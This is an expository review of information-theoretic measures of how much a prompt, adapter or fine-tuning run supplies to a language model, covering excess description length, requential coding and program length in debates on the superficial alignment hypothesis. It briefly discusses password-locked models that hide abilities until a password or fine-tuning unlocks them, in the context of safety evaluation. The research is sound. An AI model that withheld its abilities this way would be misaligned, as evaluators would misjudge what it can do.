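The data-processing objection applies to adapters too. The text of a GSM8K problem determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense neither the frozen model nor the adapter adds any information about the answer. Mutual information also doesn't count the contents of a French–English dictionary, because the best possible predictor may contain one. A measure of what an intervention supplies therefore has to include how hard the predictor is to find or how much information it takes to send it.

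For adapters, the equivalent of V is the set of models that a given kind of intervention can produce from the frozen one. An ability may be usable with one kind of intervention but not another. For example, fine-tuning brought out the password-locked models' abilities, but ordinary prompts did not. If V is too large, the result no longer depends on the frozen model. This happens with an unlimited probe and, as Zeng and Lee proved, with LoRA at high rank.

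The prequential code needs only labels, probabilities and a repeatable training procedure, so it applies to elicitation interventions with little change. An evaluator can use it to compare a probe, an adapter and full fine-tuning on the same labels without deciding how many bits to assign to each weight. For this reason, Donoway and colleagues consider it particularly suitable for fine-tuning.

Control tasks are harder to transfer to adapters. A probe reads one layer and leaves the model's computation unchanged, so its success shows that the property is readable there, but not that the model uses it. An adapter in an early layer can make later layers carry out steps they wouldn't otherwise have performed on that question, so the frozen model can help the adapter fit random labels too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem with a probe that works through a prompt. The probe scored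 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it look like the least selective probe tested, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. An evaluator who subtracts an adapter's score on random labels may therefore also subtract some of the frozen model's contribution.

Long answers complicate the control further. If an evaluator shuffles worked solutions among mathematics problems, an adapter can still learn the solutions' layout and vocabulary. Comparing its codelength on shuffled and real solutions would isolate what it learns about how a solution relates to its problem. Training on random tokens instead would remove the layout and vocabulary too, so the difference in codelength would include both learning the format and learning to solve the problems.

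The initial codelength per label also differs between probes and adapters. An untrained probe contains no information about the labels, so the first labels take as many bits to encode as they would with no model. A LoRA adapter starts from the frozen model's own predictions, which may already be good. A short total codelength can therefore reflect an ability that the model already showed before the intervention, and the evaluator needs to look at how far the number of bits per label falls during training.

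## Excess description length as a test of elicited or taught ability

Excess description length (EDL) measures how far and how quickly the bits per label fall during training. For n training labels, Donoway and colleagues define it as

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − nL

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode label i with the model as it was just before training on that label, and L is the average number of bits per label that the final model needs on new examples from the same source. The sum is the prequential codelength. It covers only the first pass through the data, even if training continues for many more, because Bob can reuse the labels once he has them.

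Subtracting L from each term gives the same total:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Excess description length is the area between the learning curve, which plots bits per label against labels seen, and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

Suppose models A and B each train on 1,000 examples, and the loss of each falls from 4 bits per label to 0.5. Model A already had the ability and needs only one example to start giving the right kind of answer, so its loss drops to 0.5 straight away. Model B has to learn the ability, and its loss falls evenly over the whole run, averaging about 2.25 bits per label.

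| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to send the 1,000 training labels | 503.5 | about 2,250 |
| Bits the final model needs for 1,000 new labels | 500 | 500 |
| EDL | 3.5 | about 1,750 |

Both areas are 3.5 bits high, but Model A's is a rectangle one label wide and Model B's is a triangle 1,000 labels wide.

### Which final loss to subtract

Blier and Ollivier suggested a similar subtraction in 2018, but they used the final model's codelength for the training labels themselves. They interpreted the difference as the information the trained parameters contain about the data, which includes anything the model has memorized. Sending 1,000 random yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits, and a network that then memorizes them needs almost no bits to encode them again, so the difference is about 1,000 bits.

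EDL uses new labels instead. The memorized labels don't help the network predict these, so it still needs at least 1 bit for each. If the network stays suitably unsure about new cases, EDL is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. This is the simplest toy model Donoway and colleagues use to explain EDL. Evaluators can also use it as a check, because a clearly positive EDL means the labels contained something learnable.

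Surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach. If that loss is 0.2 bits per label in the example, model B's surplus description length is 2,250 − 200 = 2,050 bits. Surplus description length is never smaller than EDL, and the two are equal when training finds the best possible model. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference per example shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, if training approaches the best possible loss. Nobody knows the best possible loss for a large language model, but computing EDL takes only a training log and a test set.

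One drawback of EDL is that it is also low when a model learns nothing. Suppose model C trains on the same 1,000 examples and its loss stays at 4 bits. Its surplus description length is 3,800 bits, but its EDL is zero, lower than model A's. A low EDL therefore suggests a latent ability only if performance improved a lot, so Donoway and colleagues compare EDL with the size of the improvement.

### When EDL can be negative

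EDL should not normally be negative, because it measures absorbed information. Donoway and colleagues prove that its average over random draws of the training and test data is at least zero if no training step raises the expected loss on new examples.

The proof relies on every label in the first pass being new to the model, so encoding it takes as many bits, on average, as encoding any other new label at that point. The average value of each term ℓᵢ − L is therefore the drop in loss on new examples from that point to the end of training. If the expected loss never rises, every term has a nonnegative average, and so does their sum.

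Gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss meets the condition, and so does training that stops before it overfits. Too high a learning rate can violate it, as can training for too long on too little data. If the network that memorized random labels becomes so confident that encoding each new label takes 3 bits, its EDL is 1,000 − 3,000 = −2,000 bits.

The same reasoning gives a range for EDL. The first term is the whole improvement in loss, and no later term can be larger, so average EDL must lie between the improvement per label and n times that amount. With an improvement of 3.5 bits and 1,000 labels, the range is 3.5 to 3,500 bits. Model A is at the bottom because a single example produces the whole improvement, and model B is halfway up.

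### How much one label can reveal

Another toy model is meant to explain how a single example can elicit an ability. A learner starts with m equally likely rules for answering questions, and one example eliminates all but one of them. Donoway and colleagues argue that this example supplies log₂ m bits about the rule, even if its label is only yes or no.

On average, it can't. The average information that a label Y gives about the rule h, for a known input x, is

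I(Y; h | x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, h)

This can't be greater than H(Y | x), the uncertainty about the label itself, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose eight rules are equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for a particular question. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. A "yes" answer takes 3 bits to send and identifies the rule, so that one binary label supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But seven times out of eight the answer is "no", which takes 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules possible, so the average is 0.54 bits. A question that divides the rules four against four supplies exactly 1 bit every time, and three well-chosen questions of this kind identify the rule.

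The formal version of the claim, Proposition 5.2 in Donoway and colleagues' paper, requires that exactly one rule agrees with the observed label and that every possible label has the same number of rules predicting it. Each label therefore has one rule, so m must equal the number of possible labels. With yes-or-no labels, there are only two rules, and the example contributes 1 bit. Under the proposition, even without the equal split, one example can contribute no more to EDL than the logarithm of the number of labels. The improbable "yes" contradicts this too, because it contributes 3 bits and the limit for two labels is 1 bit.

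One example can still be enough to elicit an ability. Language models mostly answer in text, and a single text answer can distinguish among a thousand interpretations of a task, as with the different replies to "What is 2 + 2?". If a model gives equal weight to two rules that always disagree, even one yes-or-no label identifies the correct rule and saves a bit on every later question. But with a thousand candidate rules and binary labels, identifying the correct rule takes about ten examples on average, even when each question halves the list.

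### Rare topics and tasks with many parts

EDL averages over all the questions in the test set. If 1% of them concern a dangerous procedure, and the model learns to encode their answers in 5 fewer bits each, the test loss falls by only 0.05 bits per label. An evaluator worried about that procedure would need a separate test set containing only questions about it.

For teaching, Donoway and colleagues use a model based on collecting coupons. A task has K separate concepts, each training example shows one of them at random, and the learner needs Δ extra bits for any concept it hasn't met before. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

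KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

The table applies this formula to 100 concepts at 3 bits each.

| Examples | Share of concepts seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 39% | 27 | 0.54 |
| 179 | 83% | 160 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 300 | 0.30 |

After ten examples, the learner has needed nearly 3 extra bits for almost every label, but it would still need them for most new labels. EDL per example is low because little of what the learner has learned helps with the next question. EDL per example rises as more test questions involve familiar concepts, peaks at about 1.79 × K examples, where K is the number of concepts, and then falls because further examples repeat what the learner already knows. When K is 100, the peak comes at about 179 examples, well before the learner has met every concept, which takes about 519 examples on average.

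Model A's EDL, by contrast, is 3.5 bits however many examples it trains on, so its EDL per example falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose that an ability was elicited if EDL per example only falls as the dataset grows, and taught if it rises at first.

However, the signature depends on how many concepts a task has. With five concepts, the peak comes at about nine examples. An experiment whose smallest dataset has ten examples would show only the fall, so a simple skill new to the model would look elicited. Low parameter counts have the same problem with easy tasks, and in both cases the remedy is to train a control model that lacks the ability.

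### Format before ability

Many tasks also require a particular answer format, which a model usually learns quickly. In an invented example, learning the format takes 50 extra bits in total, spread over the first few answers. The ability itself reduces description length by 3 bits per answer once fully learned, and the model acquires it evenly over 10,000 examples. With 10 examples, EDL is about 50 bits, or 5 per example, and nearly all of it comes from the format. With 500 examples, EDL is about 88 bits, or 0.18 per example. With all 10,000, it is about 15,000 bits, or 1.5 per example.

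An evaluator who stopped at 500 examples would see a falling curve and conclude that the ability was latent, although the model had learned only a twentieth of it. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately first. Both are easy when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, but in a worked solution it is harder to separate the format tokens from the reasoning tokens.

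### The experiments

*Bits That Count*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests these predictions on real models. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models include Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B.

EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew when the models already had the ability, but rose at first when they had to learn it, as the coupon model predicts. This pattern held across models and tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in one example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance.

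Such results could be circular if the only evidence that an ability was latent were that the model learned it quickly. The pre-teaching experiment avoids this by controlling what the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication in operator notation, changed a later task from teaching to elicitation. The information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern of EDL per token reversed.

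This experiment is the best evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, because the experimenters trained that knowledge into the model themselves. It shows that knowing a skill lowers EDL, but an easy task would also give a low EDL, so a low value alone doesn't show that the model already had the skill. The prior knowledge was also recent and came from deliberate training, whereas an ability from pretraining may be scattered through the weights and harder to elicit.

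In another control, the experimenters randomly permuted the labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero. The models had the same amount of training on the same inputs, so EDL can't simply measure training effort.

Donoway and colleagues also divided EDL by the number of trainable parameters and found that small adapters do clearly worse than full fine-tuning once this ratio passes a threshold. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicited abilities and more than 1 bit per parameter for taught ones. For a rank-1 adapter with 2.5 million parameters, these thresholds correspond to an EDL of about 25,000 to 250,000 bits for elicitation and more than 2.5 million bits for teaching.

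The teaching threshold is not far below the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues found LoRA adapters could store, so an adapter may fall behind on a taught task because it is running out of capacity. That doesn't explain elicitation, where the adapter falls behind after using at most 5% of its capacity. Perhaps a very small adapter can't change the model's computation in the necessary way, even if the change takes few bits to specify. Donoway and colleagues don't settle the reason for the thresholds.

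The thresholds also imply that elicited and taught abilities differ less when measured in parameters than in bits. Suppose an elicited task has an EDL of 1,000 bits and a threshold of 0.05, while a taught task has an EDL of a million bits and a threshold of 1. Adapters start to fall behind below 20,000 parameters on the elicited task and below a million on the taught one. The two tasks therefore differ by a factor of 50 in parameters and 1,000 in bits.

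### How training settings change EDL

Excess description length (EDL) depends on how the evaluator trains the model. If a lower learning rate makes model B need 10,000 examples instead of 1,000 to reach the same loss, its EDL rises from 1,750 bits to 17,500, although neither the model nor the task has changed.

Batch size also affects EDL. Developers usually update a model on a batch of examples at a time, and every label in the batch has to be encoded with the model as it was before the update. With batches of 100, model A needs 4 bits for each of its first 100 labels, so its EDL is 350 bits instead of 3.5. This routine training choice therefore increases EDL a hundredfold, as much as the biggest effect of pre-teaching.

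Small datasets cause a related problem. Fine-tuning on ten examples may take dozens of passes, and the model may hardly improve during the first. EDL is then nearly the full 3.5 bits for each of the ten labels, even if the first example alone would have been enough. Blier and Ollivier's version of the prequential code reduces this problem by fully training the model on the labels sent so far before encoding the next group, but it requires more compute.

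Donoway and colleagues reply that the dependence is real and meaningful, because some training procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others. They advise using the same procedure to compare models or tasks. But one learning rate may suit a pretrained model and not its control. It would be fairer to try the same list of settings on each model and keep the lowest EDL among the runs that reach the target performance. The training procedure also must not contain the answers. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can have arbitrary prior knowledge about the task built into it, which would shorten the description of the model without being counted.

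Random error also makes an EDL of only a few bits hard to measure. The formula multiplies the test loss by n, which also multiplies any error in that loss. If the bits per label typically vary by about 1 from one example to the next, an average over 1,000 test labels will be off by about 0.03. For 1,000 training labels, this makes EDL uncertain by about 32 bits, and the random choice of training labels adds about as much again. Model A's 3.5 bits would be too small to distinguish from this error. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variance across datasets or random orderings, and an evaluator claiming an EDL of a few bits would need to average over many of them.

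### What EDL leaves out

Alice and Bob share the inputs, so EDL doesn't count the information in them. This is standard when the goal is to learn how labels depend on inputs, but it can hide part of what an intervention supplies. If each training question includes a page from a chemistry textbook, its text adds nothing to the total, even though the update depends on it. The choice of questions can also be informative, and someone trying to elicit a dangerous ability would have to obtain the questions as well as the answers. An evaluator could include the input tokens in the codelength, which gives a higher, more conservative figure.

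Donoway and colleagues cover only supervised fine-tuning and say that reinforcement learning and preference training need further theory. Those methods don't provide a fixed list of correct labels for Alice to send.

An ability present but hard to reach is a more serious problem for safety testing. A model with a strong habit of refusing or answering in another way, such as Gemma's habit of answering English questions in English, may need many examples to change, and its learning curve would look like model B's. A short prompt might bring out the same ability at once. A high EDL therefore shows that this training procedure needed many bits, but another intervention might need far fewer. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not knowledge or understanding.

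### How far prequential estimates overstate

EDL is a difference between two codelengths, so there is no message of that length from which Bob could rebuild the trained model. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use almost the same quantity, the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, to estimate how much structure a model with limited computing power can extract from data. They call it a simple heuristic and recommend a more rigorous method based on comparing a teacher model with a student.

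Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, turn that comparison into a working code. Alice has a teacher model, which usually learns from real data, and she and Bob have identical copies of a student model. They repeat four steps:

1. Both use the student and a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of possible training batches.
2. Alice uses the teacher to choose one, by a rule which ensures that the chosen batches look like samples from the teacher.
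3. She sends Bob its number.
4. Both train their copy of the student on that batch.

Sending the number takes, on average, a little more than KL(teacher ‖ student) bits. The KL divergence measures how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. If the two agree completely, Alice can always choose the first batch, and the message is very short. An ordinary prequential code would still have to encode every unpredictable word in the batch.

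Qiu and colleagues tested this on transformers with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or images. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. The full prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits it takes to store the model's weights at 32 bits each, so it was useless as a description of the model. Subtracting the final codelength of the data lowered the estimate, but it was still well above the length of the requential code.

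That subtraction is very close to EDL here, because models that see each example only once have similar losses on old and new data. It removes the unpredictable part of the data, but at every step it still counts the whole remaining gap between the current model and the final one, even though each step closes only a small part of it. Using a teacher that stays slightly ahead of the student avoids most of this overcounting.

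Suppose model B's teacher is always ten examples ahead of the student, so its loss is 0.035 bits per label lower. If each message takes about as many bits as this difference, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 labels take about 35 bits instead of 1,750. Model A's single jump would still take 3.5 bits, so the ratio between the two models would shrink from 500 to 10. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that EDL may exaggerate the contrast between elicited and taught abilities as well as the absolute number of bits. Qiu and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so we can't tell from their results how large the effect is in fine-tuning.

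Requential coding isn't a ready replacement for EDL. Each message has an overhead of up to about 5 bits plus a small logarithmic term, which is negligible for batches of a million tokens but larger than model A's entire EDL. The code describes the student, not the teacher, so an evaluator measuring an existing model has to train a student to imitate it. The code also never gets shorter, even when the student forgets something it learned earlier.

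### Information held in the trained weights

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, return to Blier and Ollivier's version of the subtraction, which uses the training labels. They call the difference the regret, R. It equals EDL plus a term for overfitting:

R = EDL + n · (test loss − training loss)

For the memorized random labels, EDL is zero and the second term is 1,000 bits, which gives the regret of 1,000 bits found earlier.

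Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the regret contains the description of the trained model. Yang and colleagues prove a precise version. Under one condition, and averaging over possible training sets,

E[R] ≥ I(θ; Y | X)

where θ stands for the trained weights, Y for the training labels and X for the inputs. The right-hand side is the information that the weights hold about the labels. If training has no randomness of its own, it is also the average length of the best possible code for the weights, given the inputs and the training procedure.

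The condition is that the trained model gives its training labels at least as high a probability as someone could by inferring them from the weights. This is plausible when the model fits its labels well and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It can fail if the model underfits or memorizes so thoroughly that the weights identify the labels almost uniquely. Yang and colleagues say that nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network.

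The theorem gives a lower bound on the regret but doesn't apply to EDL, which can be zero even when the weights store a thousand memorized labels. This suits EDL's purpose, because memorized labels are not an ability, but it also means that EDL is not an upper bound on the total information an intervention wrote into the weights.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on test errors from the regret, but the version for training without randomness never rules anything out. Their argument divides a pool of labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set, and it has to allow for every possible division. Four examples can be divided into two for training and two for testing in six ways. If the model gets both training examples right and both test examples wrong, a random division had a 1 in 6 chance of putting both errors in the test set. Because the argument allows for all six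 divisions, the limit excludes only outcomes much less likely than 1 in 6, so it permits a model that fails on every test example. The same happens with sets of any size.

Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. An existing estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with that gap. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the relationship between the regret and the gap was similarly strong across 99 networks, except for three that had barely learned their training data and had negative regret. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since the regret is EDL plus n times the gap.

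## The shortest program that adapts a model to a task

The length of a program can measure prompts, training data and weights in the same unit. A code for training labels can't measure every intervention, because someone can write a good prompt without any labels. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adopted program length to clarify a dispute about how much language models learn after pretraining.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

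In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant. They argued that, if the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

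Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet when an AI judge compared the two models' answers to the mathematics problems, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the other model's in only 0.24%, so preference ratings can hide a large difference in ability. About 100 examples were enough to get the format of the answers right, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

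Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also rejects the hypothesis, despite believing that training after pretraining mostly elicits what is already there. In an earlier Interconnects blog post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert argues that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on many other reasoning tests. Lambert doesn't consider a change of that size superficial, but concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

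Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the dispute persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Supporters of the hypothesis pointed out that adaptation needs few examples, that it changes few parameters, or that it works with a prompt alone, but they had no common scale for comparing these claims.

### Defining task complexity

A task T consists of a distribution of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at score d is

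C(T, d) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d

The program has to be self-contained, so a program that uses a language model must include its weights. The conditional version, C(T, d | θ), gives the program free access to a model's weights θ. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

I(T, d; θ) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | θ)

Suppose the shortest self-contained program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems is a billion bits long, and the shortest one with access to a model is 5,000. The model then holds nearly a billion bits of information about the task. For balancing a pole, the shortest program might be 200 bits long with or without the model, so the model would hold no information about that task. The difference between the two lengths therefore distinguishes a latent ability from an easy task, which the length of the adaptation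 program can't do by itself.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short program with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how short the program must be or how high it must score, so they plot the whole curve of length against score. This answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because a short program may reach a good score even if the best score needs a far longer one. But it also means giving up, at least for tasks like mathematics, Zhou and colleagues' prediction that a few examples are enough. Unless someone sets a maximum length and a target score, it's hard to say what curve would refute this new version of the hypothesis.

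### Kolmogorov complexity and upper bounds

Task complexity extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results. Task complexity reduces to Kolmogorov complexity when a task has no input and accepts only one exact string as output. It also covers tasks with infinitely many inputs and programs that get only some answers right.

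No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one existed, a short program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But by definition, no program under a million bits can print that string. Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of task complexity, so no program can compute task complexity in general either.

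The length of any working program is still an upper bound on complexity, but I(T, d; θ) is a difference between two complexities, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the difference in either direction. Finding a short program for school mathematics without a pretrained model would also be very hard. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore estimate only C(T, d | θ). They suggest that I(T, d; θ) could show whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier, but they have no way to measure it.

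### Three kinds of program

Their programs are Python scripts that run one of three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) or Olmo3 (7 or 32 billion). A program's length is the size of its script plus the size of any data or weights stored with it.

A prompt program stores a compressed prompt, which it decompresses and puts before each question. The prompt contains worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

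A data program stores training examples compressed with the prequential code and repeats the training as it decompresses them. Its length includes the whole codelength, not just the part counted as excess description length.

An adapter program stores trained weights, normally at 16 bits each. In one variant, Bayesian-LoRA, training also sets the rank of each adapter and the number of bits per weight.

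The prompt and data programs compress text by arithmetic coding with the model's own predictions. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives every possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the actual token and divides that slice in the same way for the next token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the final slice is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625 wide. Any number inside it identifies all three tokens, and specifying such a number takes about −log₂ 0.0625 = 4 bits. A receiver with the same model can reconstruct the slices and recover the tokens. To save time, Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't run the coder but estimate the compressed length by adding up −log₂ p for the tokens, where p is each token's probability.

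The same prompt takes fewer bits to encode with a model that predicts its wording better. When a large model needs a shorter program than a small one, part of the difference may come from the large model predicting ordinary text better.

The mathematics dataset was an extended version of GSM8K's training set with 395,000 examples. The whole set compresses to about 30 million bits with SmolLM3, or only about 76 bits per example.

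### How short the programs were

The table gives three of their results. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Task | Score before | Program length | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | at most 29.6% | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | at most 29.6% | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 22.63 BLEU | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |

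The two short programs are each about 500 bytes, and much of that is code. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, compared with 2,952 bits for the script that runs the model with no adaptation. Most of the shortest programs use prompts. If these two do, their compressed prompts take only 654 bits for mathematics and 288 bits for translation.

A 654-bit prompt could hold only around 65 answers, so it can't have supplied the more than 400 additional answers that Olmo3-32B would get right on a 1,000-question test. Part of the gain may come from format, since a pretrained model with no prompt has little indication of how to present its answer.

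The next six points on GSM8K took a 151-kilobyte program, about 275 times as long, and the longest programs did not do substantially better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the best possible score may take considerably more information. Better training might also help, since SmolLM3, with a tenth as many parameters, scores 82.8% after its developers' post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining).

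Prompts generally gave the best scores at the shortest program lengths, training data at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. This order depends partly on how the adapters were stored. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B takes 40 million bits at 16 bits per number, more than the whole compressed mathematics dataset, so ordinary LoRA adapters were too long to compete at short lengths. Zhu and colleagues compressed updates for other tasks to under 8,000 bits, and the 13-parameter update trained on GSM8K takes 208 bits, so better-compressed adapters might well compete with prompts.

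Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining data and parameters. Their program trained the model on a small set of examples, saved each weight update, and used a few learned numbers to scale the updates. It didn't beat the existing curves, and they couldn't tell whether those curves were already close to the best possible or this method was poor.

### Random, pretrained and post-trained models

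To see where the ability comes from, they drew the same curves for models at different stages of training. The best score that any program reached with Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. The programs included full fine-tuning on the whole dataset, so the dataset alone was not enough to teach a random network school mathematics. This is the study's best evidence that GSM8K is a complex task, although a short program of some other kind might solve it.

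The contrast was weaker on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". Olmo3-7B scored 26.6% with random weights and 68.5% with pretrained ones. Meaningless text can still avoid commas or capital letters, which may explain the score with random weights.

Reaching the pretrained Olmo3-7B's best GSM8K score took a program of about 5 million bits. Pretrained SmolLM3 appeared to need 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best, which is why the study's summary mentions programs of gigabytes. That is the size of all SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. But the fine-tuned weights came from training on a dataset that takes up about 30 million bits. A program that contains the dataset and repeats the training run would produce the same weights, if the run is exactly reproducible, and would be more than a thousand times shorter. The data programs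 may have missed this score because they used learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, while full-model training used 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either model's scores. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take the shorter programs as a sign that post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

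However, the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, as the paper acknowledges. A post-trained model may need only a short program because its developers had already supplied the information that a longer one would contain. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, and its developers also trained it on 3.2 trillion tokens between the pretrained checkpoint and post-training. None of this counts toward the length of a program that starts from the finished model. The 24 extra points on GSM8K are especially hard to attribute to pretraining, since no program produced them from the pretrained model.

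### One-bit weight differences

In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had started from a similar intuition, that fine-tuning adds less information than pretraining and should therefore compress well. They subtracted a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights and kept only the sign of each difference. They then multiplied the signs in each matrix by one number, initially the average size of the differences, and adjusted these numbers until the compressed model's outputs resembled those of the fine-tuned model.

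On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B scored 13.57% before fine-tuning, 22.74% after it, and 20.24% with the one-bit update. One bit per weight preserved about 73% of the gain. Compressing the same update to a rank-16 matrix reduced the score to 5.05%, below the pretrained model's score. A full fine-tuning update can therefore keep most of its benefit after very coarse rounding even when a low-rank matrix approximates it poorly, so its size can look very different when measured in parameters than in bits.

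Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that even one bit per weight overstates the information, because their mathematics dataset is much smaller than that. Their argument works for small fine-tuning runs but may not for the post-training of a commercial assistant. If SmolLM3's 37.5 billion post-training tokens took only 0.1 bits each to encode, they would take 3.75 billion bits in total, more than the 3 billion needed for the model's weights at one bit each.

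### Training only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined "superficial" by where a change happens in the model. They froze the internal layers of pretrained Llama 2 models and trained only the output layer to imitate the chat versions. The output layer turns the last internal vector into scores for the next token. They counted anything this layer could learn as superficial, because it could change the choice of words but not how the model processed the text.

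This recovered all of the chat models' improvement in safety, on average 78% of their improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% on GSM8K. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the modified model copied the chat model's orderly style and calculated the three subtotals correctly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper changes in reasoning.

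Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B and got programs that were neither short nor accurate. Output layers are large. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the layer has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to call something superficial only if a linear layer can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues had argued similarly about probes.

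The two definitions measure different things. A prompt of a few hundred bits can affect every layer of the model, while billions of bits in the output layer can only change how it chooses words. Program length better measures how much information an intervention supplied, but it doesn't distinguish a change in style from a change in reasoning. Style and reasoning are also closely connected, because a different opening can lead to a different method. Many of the word changes that Chen and colleagues found organize the answer. One is a switch to "To" at the start, the same token that Sinii and colleagues' steering vector made more likely.

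### Software libraries

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so none of that code counts toward the length of a program. This is reasonable for general tools, since every program needs them. But a library containing the whole adaptation program would reduce the program to a single line. They point out this loophole and say they didn't use it. The most specialized library they use compresses text with language models.

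A standard theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. Between any two general-purpose machines, a task's complexity differs by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every task, because a translator lets one machine run programs written for the other. That number is roughly the length of the translator, which could easily exceed 4,000 bits, so the theorem gives little reason to trust the exact lengths of the shortest programs. Comparing two programs written for the same machine with the same libraries is more reliable.

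### The search for a program

Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. Suppose a password-locked model has a password of 40 random bits. A very short script can unlock the hidden ability by adding the password to every prompt, but someone guessing passwords would need about 550 billion attempts on average. The script's length correctly indicates that the ability is present, but not how easily an outsider could unlock it. Fine-tuning may be much quicker than guessing, as Greenblatt and colleagues found.

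Two searches can also use very different amounts of compute to find programs of the same length. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters with as few as one parameter. They loaded a candidate adapter, counted how many of a random batch of problems the model solved, and used a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next candidate. With up to four parameters, this search matched or beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using about 30% of the training compute.

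The difference was greater when they searched for the best accuracy with the model always choosing its most probable next token. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after the model had written an average of about 2,000 answers, compared with 101,000 for GRPO. At 16 bits per parameter, a four-parameter adapter takes 64 bits whichever method found it.

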